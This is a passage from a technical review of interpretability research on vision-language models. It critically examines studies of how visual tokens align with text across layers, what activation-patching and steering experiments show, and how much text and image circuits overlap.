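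Their method avoids the main weakness of the logit lens because each layer has its own dictionary. But the reconstruction error is a squared distance, so it grows with the length of the vectors. Krojer and colleagues found that the vectors for visual tokens in their models were often 10 to 100 times as long as those for text tokens. If the same is true of Venhoff and colleagues' model, some of the error in the early layers reflects vector length instead of content. Length has less effect on the GPT-4o judgements, which also improved in the later layers.

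### Reading with words in context

Krojer and colleagues compared visual tokens with words as they appear in sentences. They ran about three million captions through each language model and stored the vectors of individual words at eight layers. The vector for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" can therefore include information about the tower and the gold. For each visual token, they found the five stored vectors, from any of the eight layers, with the highest cosine similarity to it. GPT-5 then judged whether at least one of the five words was related to the patch or to something else in the image. It also judged the words produced by the logit lens and those from the nearest rows of the input embedding table.

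Averaged over 15 models and all layers, GPT-5 accepted 68 percent of the readings from words in context, 32 percent of those from the embedding table and 24 percent of those from the logit lens. Krojer and colleagues built nine of the models themselves by training only an adapter between a frozen encoder and a frozen language model. In nearly all of these nine, 60 to 85 percent of visual tokens were readable at every layer, including the input.

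The criterion is generous, since one loosely related word in five is enough. But it doesn't produce the result by itself. When one of the adapters had trained for only 100 steps and learned very little, GPT-5 accepted just 12 percent. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter criterion. It looked only at tokens on labelled objects and required the exact label to be among the nearest rows of the embedding table. About 2 percent of these tokens passed at the input and about 10 percent after layer 7. So a token can be close to "tower" or "stone" in context without being close to the embedding-table row for the object's name.

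Fan and colleagues also found that about 40 percent of the visual tokens in LLaVA 1.5 carry no information specific to the image. Removing the largest group of these raised the model's average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other visual tokens lowered it to 50.1. Any measure that averages over all visual tokens, including Venhoff and colleagues' rebuilding error, therefore mixes informative tokens with many uninformative ones.

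How closely image tokens resemble words depends on what the adapter was trained to do. Instead of using captions, Krojer and colleagues trained one adapter only to identify whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image. The share of readable tokens fell by 34 percentage points, and the tokens that were still readable mostly matched a few generic words such as "upper" and "background".

### Whether alignment only looks late

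Venhoff and colleagues compared visual tokens at each layer with text from the same layer. This comparison can make visual tokens appear to align with text only in later layers, even if the visual tokens never change. Suppose that, in two dimensions, the text vector for "clocks" is (1, 0) at the input and (0, 1) at layer 8, while the visual token for a clock is (0, 1) at both. The cosine between them rises from 0 to 1 only because the text vector changed.

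Krojer and colleagues found that most visual tokens at the input were nearest to text vectors from layer 8 or 16, a pattern they call the Mid-Layer Leap. The visual tokens then changed little inside the frozen language models. Their cosine similarity to their own input vectors often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, while for text tokens it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. This is probably because the image encoder has already combined information from the whole picture, whereas a text token enters the decoder as a fixed vector and gains context there.

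This stability comes partly from the length of the visual tokens' vectors. Adding the same layer output changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. When Fan and colleagues shrank LLaVA's visual tokens to a hundredth of their length, the early layers changed them much as they change text. The model also understood images less well, so the extra length seems to protect visual tokens from harmful changes.

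The pattern is weaker in models whose decoders have trained on images. All six publicly released models that Krojer and colleagues tested showed the leap, but in Qwen2-VL-7B the leap went only to layer 4 of 28. The cosine similarity between that model's visual tokens and their input vectors also fell from 0.96 to 0.10 as the tokens passed through the decoder. By the end, the visual tokens resembled their starting points no more than the text tokens resembled theirs.

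Comparing visual tokens only with text from the same layer probably explains some of Venhoff and colleagues' result, but not all of it. If a visual token at layer 1 resembles text at layer 8, an autoencoder trained on layer 1 text lacks the features to rebuild it. But in several of Krojer and colleagues' models, visual tokens were nearest to text from their own layer starting at about layer 8, well before layer 18 of 26. Gemma-2-2b was not among those models, and the eight stored layers give only a coarse picture. Applying the layer 8 autoencoder to visual tokens from layer 1 would test the explanation directly.

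Fan and colleagues tested early alignment by letting the visual tokens enter LLaVA at a later layer, retraining the model for each entry point. The average score was 52.7 with normal entry, 53.3 with entry at layer 5, 51.9 at layer 8 and 51.3 at layer 10. LLaVA therefore doesn't need its first few layers to process visual tokens, which fits the idea that the tokens already match text from slightly deeper in the network. However, the adapter could have adjusted its output to the new entry layer during retraining. Later processing still matters for some tasks. When they switched off the attention updates at the visual positions, again with retraining, the score for locating described objects in a picture fell from 54.0 to 37.2.

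Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, found that text and image activations align early even when compared at the same layer. They took the activation for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 4B and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. They then adjusted the pixels of a grey image until the difference between its activations and those of plain grey at that layer pointed in the same direction as the word's difference. If image and text activations had nothing in common at that layer, the resulting image should have looked like noise.

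At layer 1, when GPT-5 knew the category, it recognised about half of the images made for animals and activities, and 70 percent of those made for seasons, where guessing among the four would give 25 percent. Without the category, only animals were reliably recognisable. The method can't show that alignment is absent, because the search may miss a matching image that exists. Finding one shows only that some image matches the word. Ordinary photographs of Jupiter, for example, might match the word "Jupiter" less well.

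Subtracting the averages probably explains much of the difference between this result and those of other same-layer studies. All text vectors at a layer share a large component, and all visual vectors share a different one. The subtraction removes both and leaves what distinguishes Jupiter from other things. Venhoff and colleagues' autoencoders had to reconstruct the whole visual vector, including the component that only visual vectors share. The models also differ, since Gemma 3's decoder was trained on images and the Gemma 2 that Venhoff and colleagues used was not. Claims that images and text align only in late layers may therefore hold for whole vectors but not for the directions that distinguish one object from another.

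### Convergence in the final layers

In *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026) found that image and text vectors merge only near the end of the decoder. They trained the encoder, adapter and language model together, and mostly analyzed a decoder with half a billion parameters. They projected the image and text vectors at each layer onto the three directions in which the vectors vary most. In the middle layers the projections formed two separate cones, which merged by the final layers. The visual tokens changed most in the later layers, and the text tokens in the early ones. This agrees with the large changes in Qwen2-VL and suggests that visual tokens stay stable mainly when the decoder is frozen.

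The merging may have little to do with image content. Wang, Wang and Ding (2026), in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, replaced the visual tokens of 13 models with random noise, keeping the length of each vector. Accuracy on a benchmark of questions about images fell by 38 to 50 points. But four standard measures of image–text similarity didn't reliably distinguish the noise from real images. One of these is the highest cosine between a main direction of variation in the visual tokens and one in the text tokens. In the deep layers, it was close to 1 for both real images and noise.

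Wang and colleagues trace the effect to the MLPs, which process visual and text tokens with the same weights. The last matrix in each MLP stretches its output most strongly along a few directions, so any two sets of vectors that pass through it come to share those directions. Bypassing the MLPs changed the similarity about 3.5 times as much as bypassing attention. But noise overlapped with text along little more than one pair of directions, while real images overlapped with text along several more.

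Suharitdamrong and colleagues' comparison between architectures fits this explanation. They also trained models that supply image vectors afresh at each layer, so these vectors never pass through the decoder's MLPs. In those models, the image and text vectors stayed apart at every layer. Suharitdamrong and colleagues attribute this to the lack of gradual refinement, but the explanation based on shared MLP weights would also predict it. Repeating the projections with noise in place of the visual tokens would help distinguish between the two explanations.

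The rising cosine Lee and colleagues measured in GLM-5.2 could have the same origin. Any curve of image–text similarity by layer, including the one Nikankin and colleagues report, needs a noise control. The matches Krojer and colleagues found at the input don't have this problem, because those visual tokens had not yet passed through any of the decoder's weights.

### Moving early activations to late layers

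Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, used activation patching to test whether visual tokens change in any way that matters. They asked PaliGemma-3B, an 18-layer adapter model, how many objects were in each of 100 to 200 images. They saved the activations from layers 2 to 4, then ran the same input again and replaced the activations in layers 15 to 17 with the saved ones. They did this at the 1,024 image positions in one condition and at all the text positions in the other.

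They measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's original word probabilities p and the patched ones q:

KL = Σ p(w) · log(p(w) / q(w))

The sum is over all words w in the vocabulary and is 0 if patching changes nothing. The table shows the mean for PaliGemma-3B and two other models.

| Model | Early layers patched into | Image positions | Text positions |
|---|---|---|---|
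| PaliGemma-3B | 15–17 | 0.20 | 34.23 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 25–27 | 0.01 | 11.36 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 39–41 | 0.28 | 40.89 |

For comparison, the natural variation in PaliGemma-3B's output was 0.07. Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that visual tokens are already "semantically dense" when they enter the language model and need hardly any further processing, while text tokens need all of its layers.

The text result doesn't support this, because the text positions include the one from which the model generates its answer. Overwriting the vector at that position with one from layer 4 discards everything the 13 layers in between computed there, including any information from the image. A text-only model would probably break down too. The image positions never produce word scores, so the two conditions were unequal. A fairer test would leave the final position alone and patch only the earlier text,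 or replace the image with a written description and patch that.

The low figure for the image positions is also ambiguous. A change there can affect the answer only if later positions still attend to them. Neo and colleagues blocked attention from the object's visual tokens to the final position in LLaVA 1.5, and performance fell most when they did so in layers 15 to 24 of 32. If PaliGemma's later positions have already taken in most of the image information they need before layer 15, then changing the image positions after that would rarely change the answer, almost regardless of what was patched in. Patching in noise, or activations from a different image, would test this. When Shanbhag and colleagues moved the early visual activations into the middle layers instead, the mean divergence rose to 0.89, so the early and middle states are less interchangeable than the figure of 0.20 suggests.

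They also cite the high cosine similarity between each visual token and its state one layer later, which stayed nearly constant up to layer 10. But small changes between layers can add up. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, and five such turns in the same direction would leave a vector perpendicular to its original direction. Krojer and colleagues' comparison with the input vector is better evidence of stability because it measures the total change.

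One of Shanbhag and colleagues' own results contradicts the claim that text needs the full depth of the network. In PaliGemma2-10B, moving text activations from layers 2–6 into the last layers lowered the correct answer's score by 16.70, but moving those from layers 18–22 lowered it by only 0.21. So about halfway through the 42 layers, the final position already held the answer or enough information to produce it. Unless the model was defaulting to a common number, it had also extracted the necessary information from the image by then, which doesn't fit the idea that it uses images only in the last layers.

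### Replacing visual tokens with words

Shanbhag and colleagues then tested whether the difference in "density" affects how much attention visual tokens receive. For each of 100 images, they chose eight meaningful words from the caption, found the visual token closest to each word's vector at the input, and replaced that token with the word's vector, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. Attention to the eight positions rose in the early, middle and late layers of all three models. They take this to mean that the decoder attends less to visual tokens because these require less processing.

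But a word vector differs from a visual token in length as well as density, and it lies in the region of the space that the decoder learned to associate with text. A single word surrounded by image patches may attract attention just because it's unusual. Shanbhag and colleagues argue that meaning can't be the cause, since each word replaced its closest visual token. Yet few visual tokens match the right entry in the embedding table at the input, so closeness there is a poor guide to meaning. Inserting unrelated words, or visual tokens rescaled to the length of word vectors, would help separate these possibilities.

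Their measure of density is also informal. They compared the neighbours of vocabulary words, which were mostly spelling variants, with those of a few hand-picked patches, which were similar patches in the same picture. Patches of one fruit bowl would resemble each other even if the vectors encoded little more than colour and texture.

The attention figures also need care. In PaliGemma-3B, the mean attention per image token peaked at 0.0013. Over 1,024 tokens that adds up to 1.33, but the attention weights from one position can't sum to more than 1. In Qwen2-VL, the image comes before the question, as it does in most current models according to *Encoded but Unused* (2026), so the mask on later positions prevents image positions from attending to the question. Shanbhag and colleagues nevertheless interpret the complete absence of attention from image positions to text as a lack of integration.

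A model can also attend more to visual tokens without using them better. Shanbhag and colleagues don't report whether the replaced tokens made the answers more accurate. Krojer and colleagues say they haven't studied whether the words they read from visual tokens affect what the model does, so many of the 68 percent of visual tokens that are readable may play no part in the answer.

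## Whether distance between image and text representations causes different answers

A vision-language model may answer the image and text versions of a task differently because it represents them as vectors in different regions of its internal space. Van Sprang and colleagues propose this explanation for the inconsistent answers they found with REST. If this distance causes the inconsistency, moving a model's image vectors closer to its text vectors should make its answers agree more often.

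In principle, distance between image and text representations need not cause different answers, because training can fit the decoder's weights to representations in two regions as well as in one. If every visual token were shifted by the same fixed amount, for example, the model could learn to cancel the shift. Distance would then matter only where training had not compensated for it.

### A correlation across eleven models

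To measure similarity, van Sprang and colleagues took 1,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet and added each label as text and as an image of the written label. They averaged the token vectors of each input, then found the text with the highest cosine similarity to each image. A model's score is the share of images whose closest text is their own label. They computed this score at every layer, matching images to text and text to images, and kept the best layer.

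Matched items were more similar than unmatched ones, and images of written labels matched the text better than photographs did. Models with higher scores tended to have higher render-equivalence rates in REST. The analysis needs access to activations, so it covers only REST's eleven open models.

Retrieval accuracy doesn't directly measure how far apart the image and text vectors are. Suppose the text vectors for "cat" and "dog" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the matching photographs have the vectors (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10). The cat photograph has a cosine of 0.10 with "cat" and 0 with "dog", so the model matches it to the right word. It matches the dog photograph correctly for the same reason. The model gets a perfect score although both photographs' vectors are nearly perpendicular to those of both words. *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) compares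 pretrained versions of models like CLIP and finds that some with similar retrieval accuracy have very different gaps between images and text.

General ability could also produce the correlation. Models that did well on REST also did well on MMMU, a broad test of college-level questions with images. A more capable model may match photographs to words better and also answer more consistently, without either causing the other. The eleven models come from only six families, so they aren't eleven independent cases. Van Sprang and colleagues leave causation to future work. They suggest training a model to make its representations more similar, then checking whether its consistency rises. That experiment would need a second model for comparison, with the same amount of extra training but no alignment objective.

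*On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which an added training penalty narrowed the gap between CLIP's image and text representations and also improved image classification. But *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations* (2026) notes that the gap's effects vary with the setting and are still debated. Distance could easily matter more in CLIP than in a decoder, because CLIP classifies images by comparing image and text vectors directly, which a decoder doesn't do.

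In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue for a stronger version of the hypothesis, that larger models won't close the gap because images and text contain different information. In one of their examples, two photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but their captions have a similarity of only 0.44. They also tested analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". Text models ranked the right answer among the top ten more than 75 percent of the time, and vision models did so less than 45 percent of the time. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that no linear map can align image and text vectors.

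Their theorem supports a weaker claim than that. Under the theorem, an exact linear map from one set of vectors to another exists only if every linear relation in the first set also holds in the second, so analogies that hold in text but not in images rule out such a map from text to images. But an adapter maps images to text, and a linear map in that direction can create analogies that the images lacked. Photographs and captions also differ in content, whereas a printed question and its typed version contain the same words.

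Gideoni and colleagues also left a concept out of the paired images and text used to train a vision-language model. The model then failed to recognise the concept, although its encoder and its language model had each learned it. This experiment changed the training data rather than the distance between image and text vectors. It shows that the connection between the encoder and the language model didn't extend to the missing concept, which could happen at any distance.

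### Perturbing the answer directly

Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, changed activations while the models ran. They compared audio with images, so their results apply to text only by analogy. Unlike text, audio and images both pass through an encoder before they reach the decoder.

Cho and Park gave three models (Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma-4-E4B and MiniCPM-o 4.5) two sets of multiple-choice questions. They presented the evidence for each question as either sound or an image, and the options always as text. The models chose different letters for the two versions on 23 to 70 percent of the items, depending on the model and question set. Cho and Park studied the vector h at the final position, from which the model produces its letter. This is a text position in both versions, so they were not measuring the distance between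 visual tokens and words.

To locate the answer, Cho and Park first trained a linear probe at each layer to predict which letter the model would choose, whether or not that letter was correct. The probe has one weight vector for each of the four letters, but adding the same number to all four scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so its predictions depend on only three dimensions, which form the answer subspace. At the last layer, the probe identified the model's letter in 94 to nearly 100 percent of cases. When they rearranged the options, it still identified the model's new letter at least 94.8 percent of the time.

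They then removed the answer component from each vector:

r = h − QQᵀh

The three columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the answer subspace. A second probe took r from the audio version, r from the image version and the difference between them as input, and predicted whether the model's two letters would differ. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.66 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Two directions were enough for most of this accuracy, and Cho and Park call the plane spanned by these directions the disagreement-predictive subspace. A probe restricted to the answer subspace was less accurate, scoring from 0.50 to 0.65.

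That comparison understates how informative the answer subspace is. The subspace contains both answer letters, which is enough information to determine whether they differ, but a linear probe can't be used to determine this. If two options are coded as +1 and −1, the answers agree at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) and differ at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), and no straight line separates the two groups.

Cho and Park next pushed h along a direction in each subspace, about three quarters of the way through the decoder. In the answer subspace, they pushed from the model's current letter toward the next one. In the predictive subspace, they pushed from the average for items with agreement toward the average for items with disagreement. As a control, they pushed h in a random plane outside the answer subspace. They measured each push in standard deviations of the activations within its own subspace. The table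 shows the percentage of answers that changed, as a range over the three models and two question sets.

| Size of push | Answer subspace | Predictive subspace | Random plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5–27.5 | 0–1.0 | 0–1.0 |
| 10 | 17.0–81.0 | 0–2.0 | 0–1.5 |
| 20 | 48.5–99.5 | 0–3.0 | 0.5–4.5 |
| 40 | 82.5–100 | 0–5.0 | 0.5–9.0 |

The pushes are less evenly matched than the table suggests. For Qwen2.5-Omni on one question set, one standard deviation was a distance of 7.24 in the answer subspace and 0.84 in the predictive subspace. A push of 5 standard deviations in the answer subspace was therefore about as long as a push of 40 in the predictive subspace. The first changed 9.0 percent of answers and the second changed 1.5 percent, so the answer subspace still had more effect, but by a much smaller margin. In one check, later layers also shrank the push in the predictive subspace from 40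 standard deviations to about 4.

A direction can predict disagreement without influencing it. For example, harder questions may produce more disagreement and also shift the final vector in a particular direction. Adding that shift to an easy question's vector doesn't make the question hard, and by that layer the model has already done most of the computation for its answer. Cho and Park acknowledge that their predictive directions may partly reflect difficulty or ambiguity.

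For each combination of model and question set, the researchers took 60 items on which the audio and image versions had produced the same letter, then tried to create disagreement. If both answers were B, a successful push toward C in the image version alone would change only the image answer to C, while the same push in both versions would change both answers to C. With pushes of 40 standard deviations, changing one version created disagreement on 77 to 100 percent of items, while changing both did so on 5 to 25 percent. With pushes of 5 standard deviations or less, changing both versions created more disagreement than changing one, because small pushes moved some answers and not others.

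Most of this result is expected because pushing the vector along the answer subspace can change the model's answer. If the image and text versions have the same answer, a push that changes only one of them makes the answers differ. The experiment therefore shows where a difference can be introduced, but not what causes it when nobody intervenes. The model's answer also doesn't depend entirely on this subspace. When Cho and Park deleted a subspace from the vector instead of pushing along it, at most 9 of 240 answers changed, even when they deleted the answer subspace.

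The models represent audio and images differently enough that a probe could tell from the final vector which one the model had received. Removing the average offset between the two kinds of vector changed the accuracy of predicting disagreement by at most 0.0031, but a small change was almost guaranteed because the offset is the same for every item and the probe's preprocessing already subtracts averages. A fixed offset could still cause disagreement by moving items that lie close to the boundary between two answer letters. Better evidence against this is that the direction separating audio from images was almost perpendicular to the answer subspace, with a cosine of at most 0.065. Subtracting the offset while the model runs would directly test whether it causes disagreement, and researchers have tried this with refusal on images.

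### Information that is present but unused

If distance isn't the obstacle, the model may encode the right information but fail to use it. *Encoded but Unused* estimates how often this happens when LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly answer questions about the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph. If the object is a yellow car, one probe applies the logit lens to the visual tokens on the car at each layer and computes the share of other colours that rank below "yellow". A classifier combines these scores across layers, and a separate probe checks whether the model has located the car.

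Both kinds of evidence were present in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's. Because the probe can be wrong, the study also gives a lower bound:

1 − (share of errors without detected evidence) / (the same share after adding noise to the object)

For LLaVA, the numerator is 15.6 percent and the bound is 77.5 percent, which together imply that the probe found no evidence in about 69 percent of the errors after the noise. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0 percent.

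These bounds assume that the probe reports evidence as missing at least as often when it really is missing as when noise hides the object. The assumption could fail for objects with a typical colour. If the model encodes a banana's shape but not its colour, the visual tokens may still rank "yellow" highly by association, and the probe would count that as evidence. Noise hides the shape as well as the colour, so testing with noise overstates how well the probe detects missing colour.

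An intervention gives the diagnosis limited support. Increasing attention from the text to the object's visual tokens corrected 25.2 percent of the errors with detected evidence and 12 percent of those without. So the probe picks out errors that are easier to fix, but about three quarters of them stayed wrong. The questions had no text version, and the models might also fail to use a fact in a written description, so these rates can't be read as a share of the performance gap between images and text.

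*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes by which image information can reach the answer. On the direct route, the final position takes image information directly from the visual tokens. On the text-mediated route, the question's tokens take in the image information first, and the final position gets it from them. To see which route Qwen3-VL-4B uses, the researchers applied activation patching to pairs of images that give different answers to the same question. They replaced the vectors at the question's positions in every layer with the vectors from the other image's run. If the answer changes to match the other image, the model is relying on those positions.

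On photographs, the answer matched the original visual tokens 96.7 percent of the time when the task was to name an object. It matched the replaced question vectors 91.4 percent of the time when the task was to say where one object was relative to another. When the task was to give the position of a single object, the route was direct for simple coloured shapes and mostly text-mediated for photographs. Listing the possible answers in the prompt also shifted object naming toward the text-mediated route.

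Blocking a route can make it look unused even when the model normally relies on it. When Salazar and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to the image, accuracy changed by less than 4 points on every task, even object naming, which normally uses that route. The question's tokens already contained enough information to make up for the blocked route. When the model received random noise as its image, together with question vectors saved from a run on the real photograph, it still named 81.9 percent of the objects correctly. Blocking attention from the question to the image did more harm, lowering accuracy on relative positions in photographs by 34.9 points.

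The attention increase in *Encoded but Unused* acted on all text tokens, so it could have helped through either route and doesn't show which one had failed. The route experiments can't show this either, because Salazar and colleagues used only pairs in which the model answered both images correctly. When the prompt listed no options, Qwen3-VL-4B correctly located only 55.7 percent of single objects in photographs, and information may have gone missing in the cases it got wrong. Repeating the replacement on matched pairs where the model answers the text version correctly but not the image version would show whether the question's tokens ever received the missing fact.

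## Separate circuits for the same task

Salazar and colleagues replaced the vectors at whole groups of positions, which shows where in the sequence a model stores the information for its answer, but not which parts of the model process that information. Nikankin and colleagues examined individual attention heads and neurons, and compared the circuits for the text and image versions of the same tasks. A circuit is the small set of components that accounts for most of a model's performance on a task. If both versions used the same circuit, the performance gap would have to come from differences in its inputs, but if each version had its own, the image circuit might work less well.

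### Five tasks and three groups of positions

The study tests Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on five tasks. Four were mentioned earlier: counting objects, naming the colour of an object at a given place in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. The fifth is arithmetic with two-digit numbers, such as "56 + 14", given either as typed text or as an image of black print on a white background.

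The gaps between the text and image versions were often large. Pixtral recalled 83.4 percent of the facts from names and 45.0 percent from photographs. Qwen solved 99.2 percent of the typed arithmetic problems and 67.6 percent of the printed ones. Gemma got 76.1 percent of the colours right from text and 46.0 percent from images. But Pixtral did better with images on counting and slightly better with them on colours (80.6 percent against 77.4).

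Nikankin and colleagues divided every prompt into three parts. The data positions contain the word list or the image, the query positions contain the question, and the generation position is the last token, from which the model produces its answer. A component in their circuits is one head or one neuron at one position, so the same head at two positions counts as two components. This requires every prompt in a task to have the same layout. For factual recall, they therefore kept only names that make exactly five tokens when combined with the preceding word "Consider".

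### How attribution patching finds a circuit

Nikankin and colleagues paired each prompt p with a random prompt p′ from the same task that has a different answer. For each component, attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how much the model's preference for p's answer would change if the component's activation came from p′:

E(u) = | (a′ − a) · (1/k) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) |

Here u is the component, a is its activation on p, and a′ is its activation on p′. The preference, LD, is the logit of the answer to p minus the logit of the answer to p′. Each gᵢ is the gradient of LD with respect to the activation of u, which measures how much LD changes per small change in that activation. The gradients are computed at k = 5 inputs on the straight line between the two prompts, with gᵢ computed at e′ + (i/k)(e − e′), where e and e′ are the vectors that enter the decoder for p and p′.

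A simpler method would use only the gradient at p. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that this underestimates a component's effect where the curve is locally flat. Suppose the preference equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that, and the activation is 2 on p and 0 on p′. Replacing the first activation with the second lowers the preference by 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0, so the simpler estimate is 0. At the five points 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the estimate is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, much closer to the true effect of 1. Averaging gradients along a line is the "integrated gradients" part of the method's full name, attribution patching with integrated gradients.

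Nikankin and colleagues averaged the scores over three quarters of the prompts and took the highest-scoring components as the circuit. On the remaining quarter, they let the circuit's components work normally and replaced the activations of all the others with those from p′. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's preference that remains:

F(c, T) = average over T of (LD_c − LD₀) / (LD − LD₀)

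T is the set of test prompts for the task and c is the circuit. LD is the intact model's preference, LD_c is the preference when only the circuit works normally, and LD₀ is the preference when every component's activation is replaced. If LD is 4, LD₀ is −4 and LD_c is 2.4, faithfulness is 6.4/8, or 80 percent.

For each task, they used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80 percent. The table shows each circuit's size as a percentage of all components.

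| Task | Qwen, text | Qwen, image | Pixtral, text | Pixtral, image | Gemma, text | Gemma, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 5 | 8 | 7 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Arithmetic | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Colours | 2 | 8 | 5 | 20 | 2 | 7 |
| Factual recall | 2 | 8 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Mood | 2 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

Nikankin and colleagues report average circuit sizes of 7 percent for text and 15 percent for images, but the sizes in the table average 5 and 13 percent. They expected image circuits to be larger because an image takes up more positions and needs components at all of them. Some circuits are probably also larger than necessary. None has a size between 10 and 20 percent, and three of the eight circuits at 20 percent have faithfulness above 92 percent, so smaller ones might have been faithful enough.

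### How much the circuits overlap

To compare two circuits, Nikankin and colleagues divided the number of components in both by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 60 components with 20 in common have an overlap of 20/100, or 0.20. Large circuits share some components by chance, so the researchers also measured the overlap of random circuits of the same sizes and rescaled the result:

normalised overlap = (overlap − random overlap) / (1 − random overlap)

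With a raw overlap of 0.20 and a random overlap of 0.05, the normalized score is (0.20 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or about 0.16. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means identical circuits. The final score averages separate results for heads and neurons, because otherwise the result would mostly reflect the neurons, which are far more numerous.

The question has nearly the same words in both versions, so its positions are easy to match. But a word in a list has no single counterpart among the image patches. For the positions that hold the list or the image, the comparison therefore covers only which heads and neurons appear, regardless of position.

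The normalised overlap was close to zero at the data positions, 12 percent on average at the query positions and 38 percent at the generation position. Little overlap is expected at the data positions, because the model has to recognise the objects in the image, while the text already names them. The low overlap at the query positions is more surprising, because the model is processing almost the same words in both versions.

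However, circuits of different sizes can't score high on this measure. Gemma's counting circuit contains 5 percent of the components for text and 20 percent for images. If the same proportions held at the query positions, and the text circuit lay entirely inside the image circuit, the raw overlap would be 0.25 and the normalised overlap about 0.22. A normalised overlap of 0.12 would then mean that about two thirds of the text circuit lay inside the image circuit. The share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger one would be a better measure here.

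### Exchanging parts between the circuits

Different components can do the same job. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues exchanged one part of the text circuit with the corresponding part of the image circuit. The exchange concerns which components work normally, and moves no activations between images and text. For the query positions, they ran the text prompts with the text circuit's components at the data and generation positions and the image circuit's components at the query positions. All other components received activations from p′, as before. They then did the reverse with the image prompts and averaged the two results:

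½ · [F(text data + image query + text generation, text prompts) + F(image data + text query + image generation, image prompts)]

They rescaled this so that 0 corresponds to putting in the same number of random components and 1 to the original circuit.

Swapping the query or generation parts had little effect on faithfulness, but swapping the data parts lowered it to the level of random components in every task.

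At the query and generation positions, the models therefore seem to have more than one set of components that can perform the task. Low overlap there isn't evidence for or against a model using the same method to count bananas in a picture as in a list. Faithfulness depends only on the final preference between two answers, and two sets of components could produce the same preference through different steps.

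The query result may also mean little for some tasks. Salazar and colleagues found that when Qwen3-VL-4B names an object, the image information mostly bypasses the query tokens, and that InternVL3.5-4B shows the same pattern. If random components at the query positions already gave nearly full faithfulness, 0 and 1 on the rescaled measure would represent almost the same faithfulness, and small variations could produce a high score.

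Each component exchanged at the data positions worked normally at every position of the image or word list, so it's hard to blame the failure on where the components were applied. The text components may not respond usefully to vectors from an image. Images and text may also get different amounts of processing. In PaliGemma-3B, Shanbhag and colleagues measured a sharp change in the text tokens at layer 7 and almost none in the visual tokens.

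Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the accuracy gap arises mainly because the models process image and text data differently. The exchange doesn't establish this, because a different circuit need not be a worse one. The data parts of Pixtral's circuits also barely overlapped on counting and colours, where Pixtral did better with images. Establishing the cause would require changing the data processing and seeing whether accuracy improves. They tried this with back-patching, which tests whether image content becomes usable too late.

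### How much circuits vary within text

Even circuits found for the same text task differ from one another, so the overlaps of 12 and 38 percent need a baseline. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly looked for circuits in three small text models, drawing a new random sample of the prompts each time. Circuits for the same model and task had an average overlap of 0.56. Changing the method's settings could lower the overlap further. For one model and task, changing how scores were averaged and how activations were replaced produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.09 with the typical one. These circuits consist of connections between components, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those of Nikankin and colleagues, but they suggest that part of the gap between 38 and 100 percent is noise from the method.

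Circuits made of single neurons vary much more between examples than circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task. When they used heads and MLP blocks as components, a median of 88.6 percent of each example's circuit recurred in at least half of the task's examples. With neurons, the median was 3.9 percent. Two methods of scoring neurons also produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.16 for the same task. Neurons determine half of Nikankin and colleagues' overlap score, so this instability could explain some of the low overlap they found. However, their circuits average over many prompts, which should make them more stable than circuits for single examples.

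High overlap can also be misleading. For circuits made up of attention heads and MLP blocks, Li and Subramani found an average overlap of 0.56 between different tasks, and removing one task's circuit hurt performance on another task about as much as removing the other task's own circuit. Many of the shared components were MLP blocks that the models use for nearly everything.

Wording alone can also change the circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) tested subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, an early text model, and found that the circuits for different sentence templates fell into two groups with almost no overlap between them. Méloux and colleagues found much more similar circuits after paraphrasing prompts (0.80), but they didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement. Nikankin and colleagues used fixed templates, and their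 text and image prompts also differ in layout. Comparing their text circuits with circuits for reworded text prompts would show how much of the low overlap between text and image circuits is specific to images.

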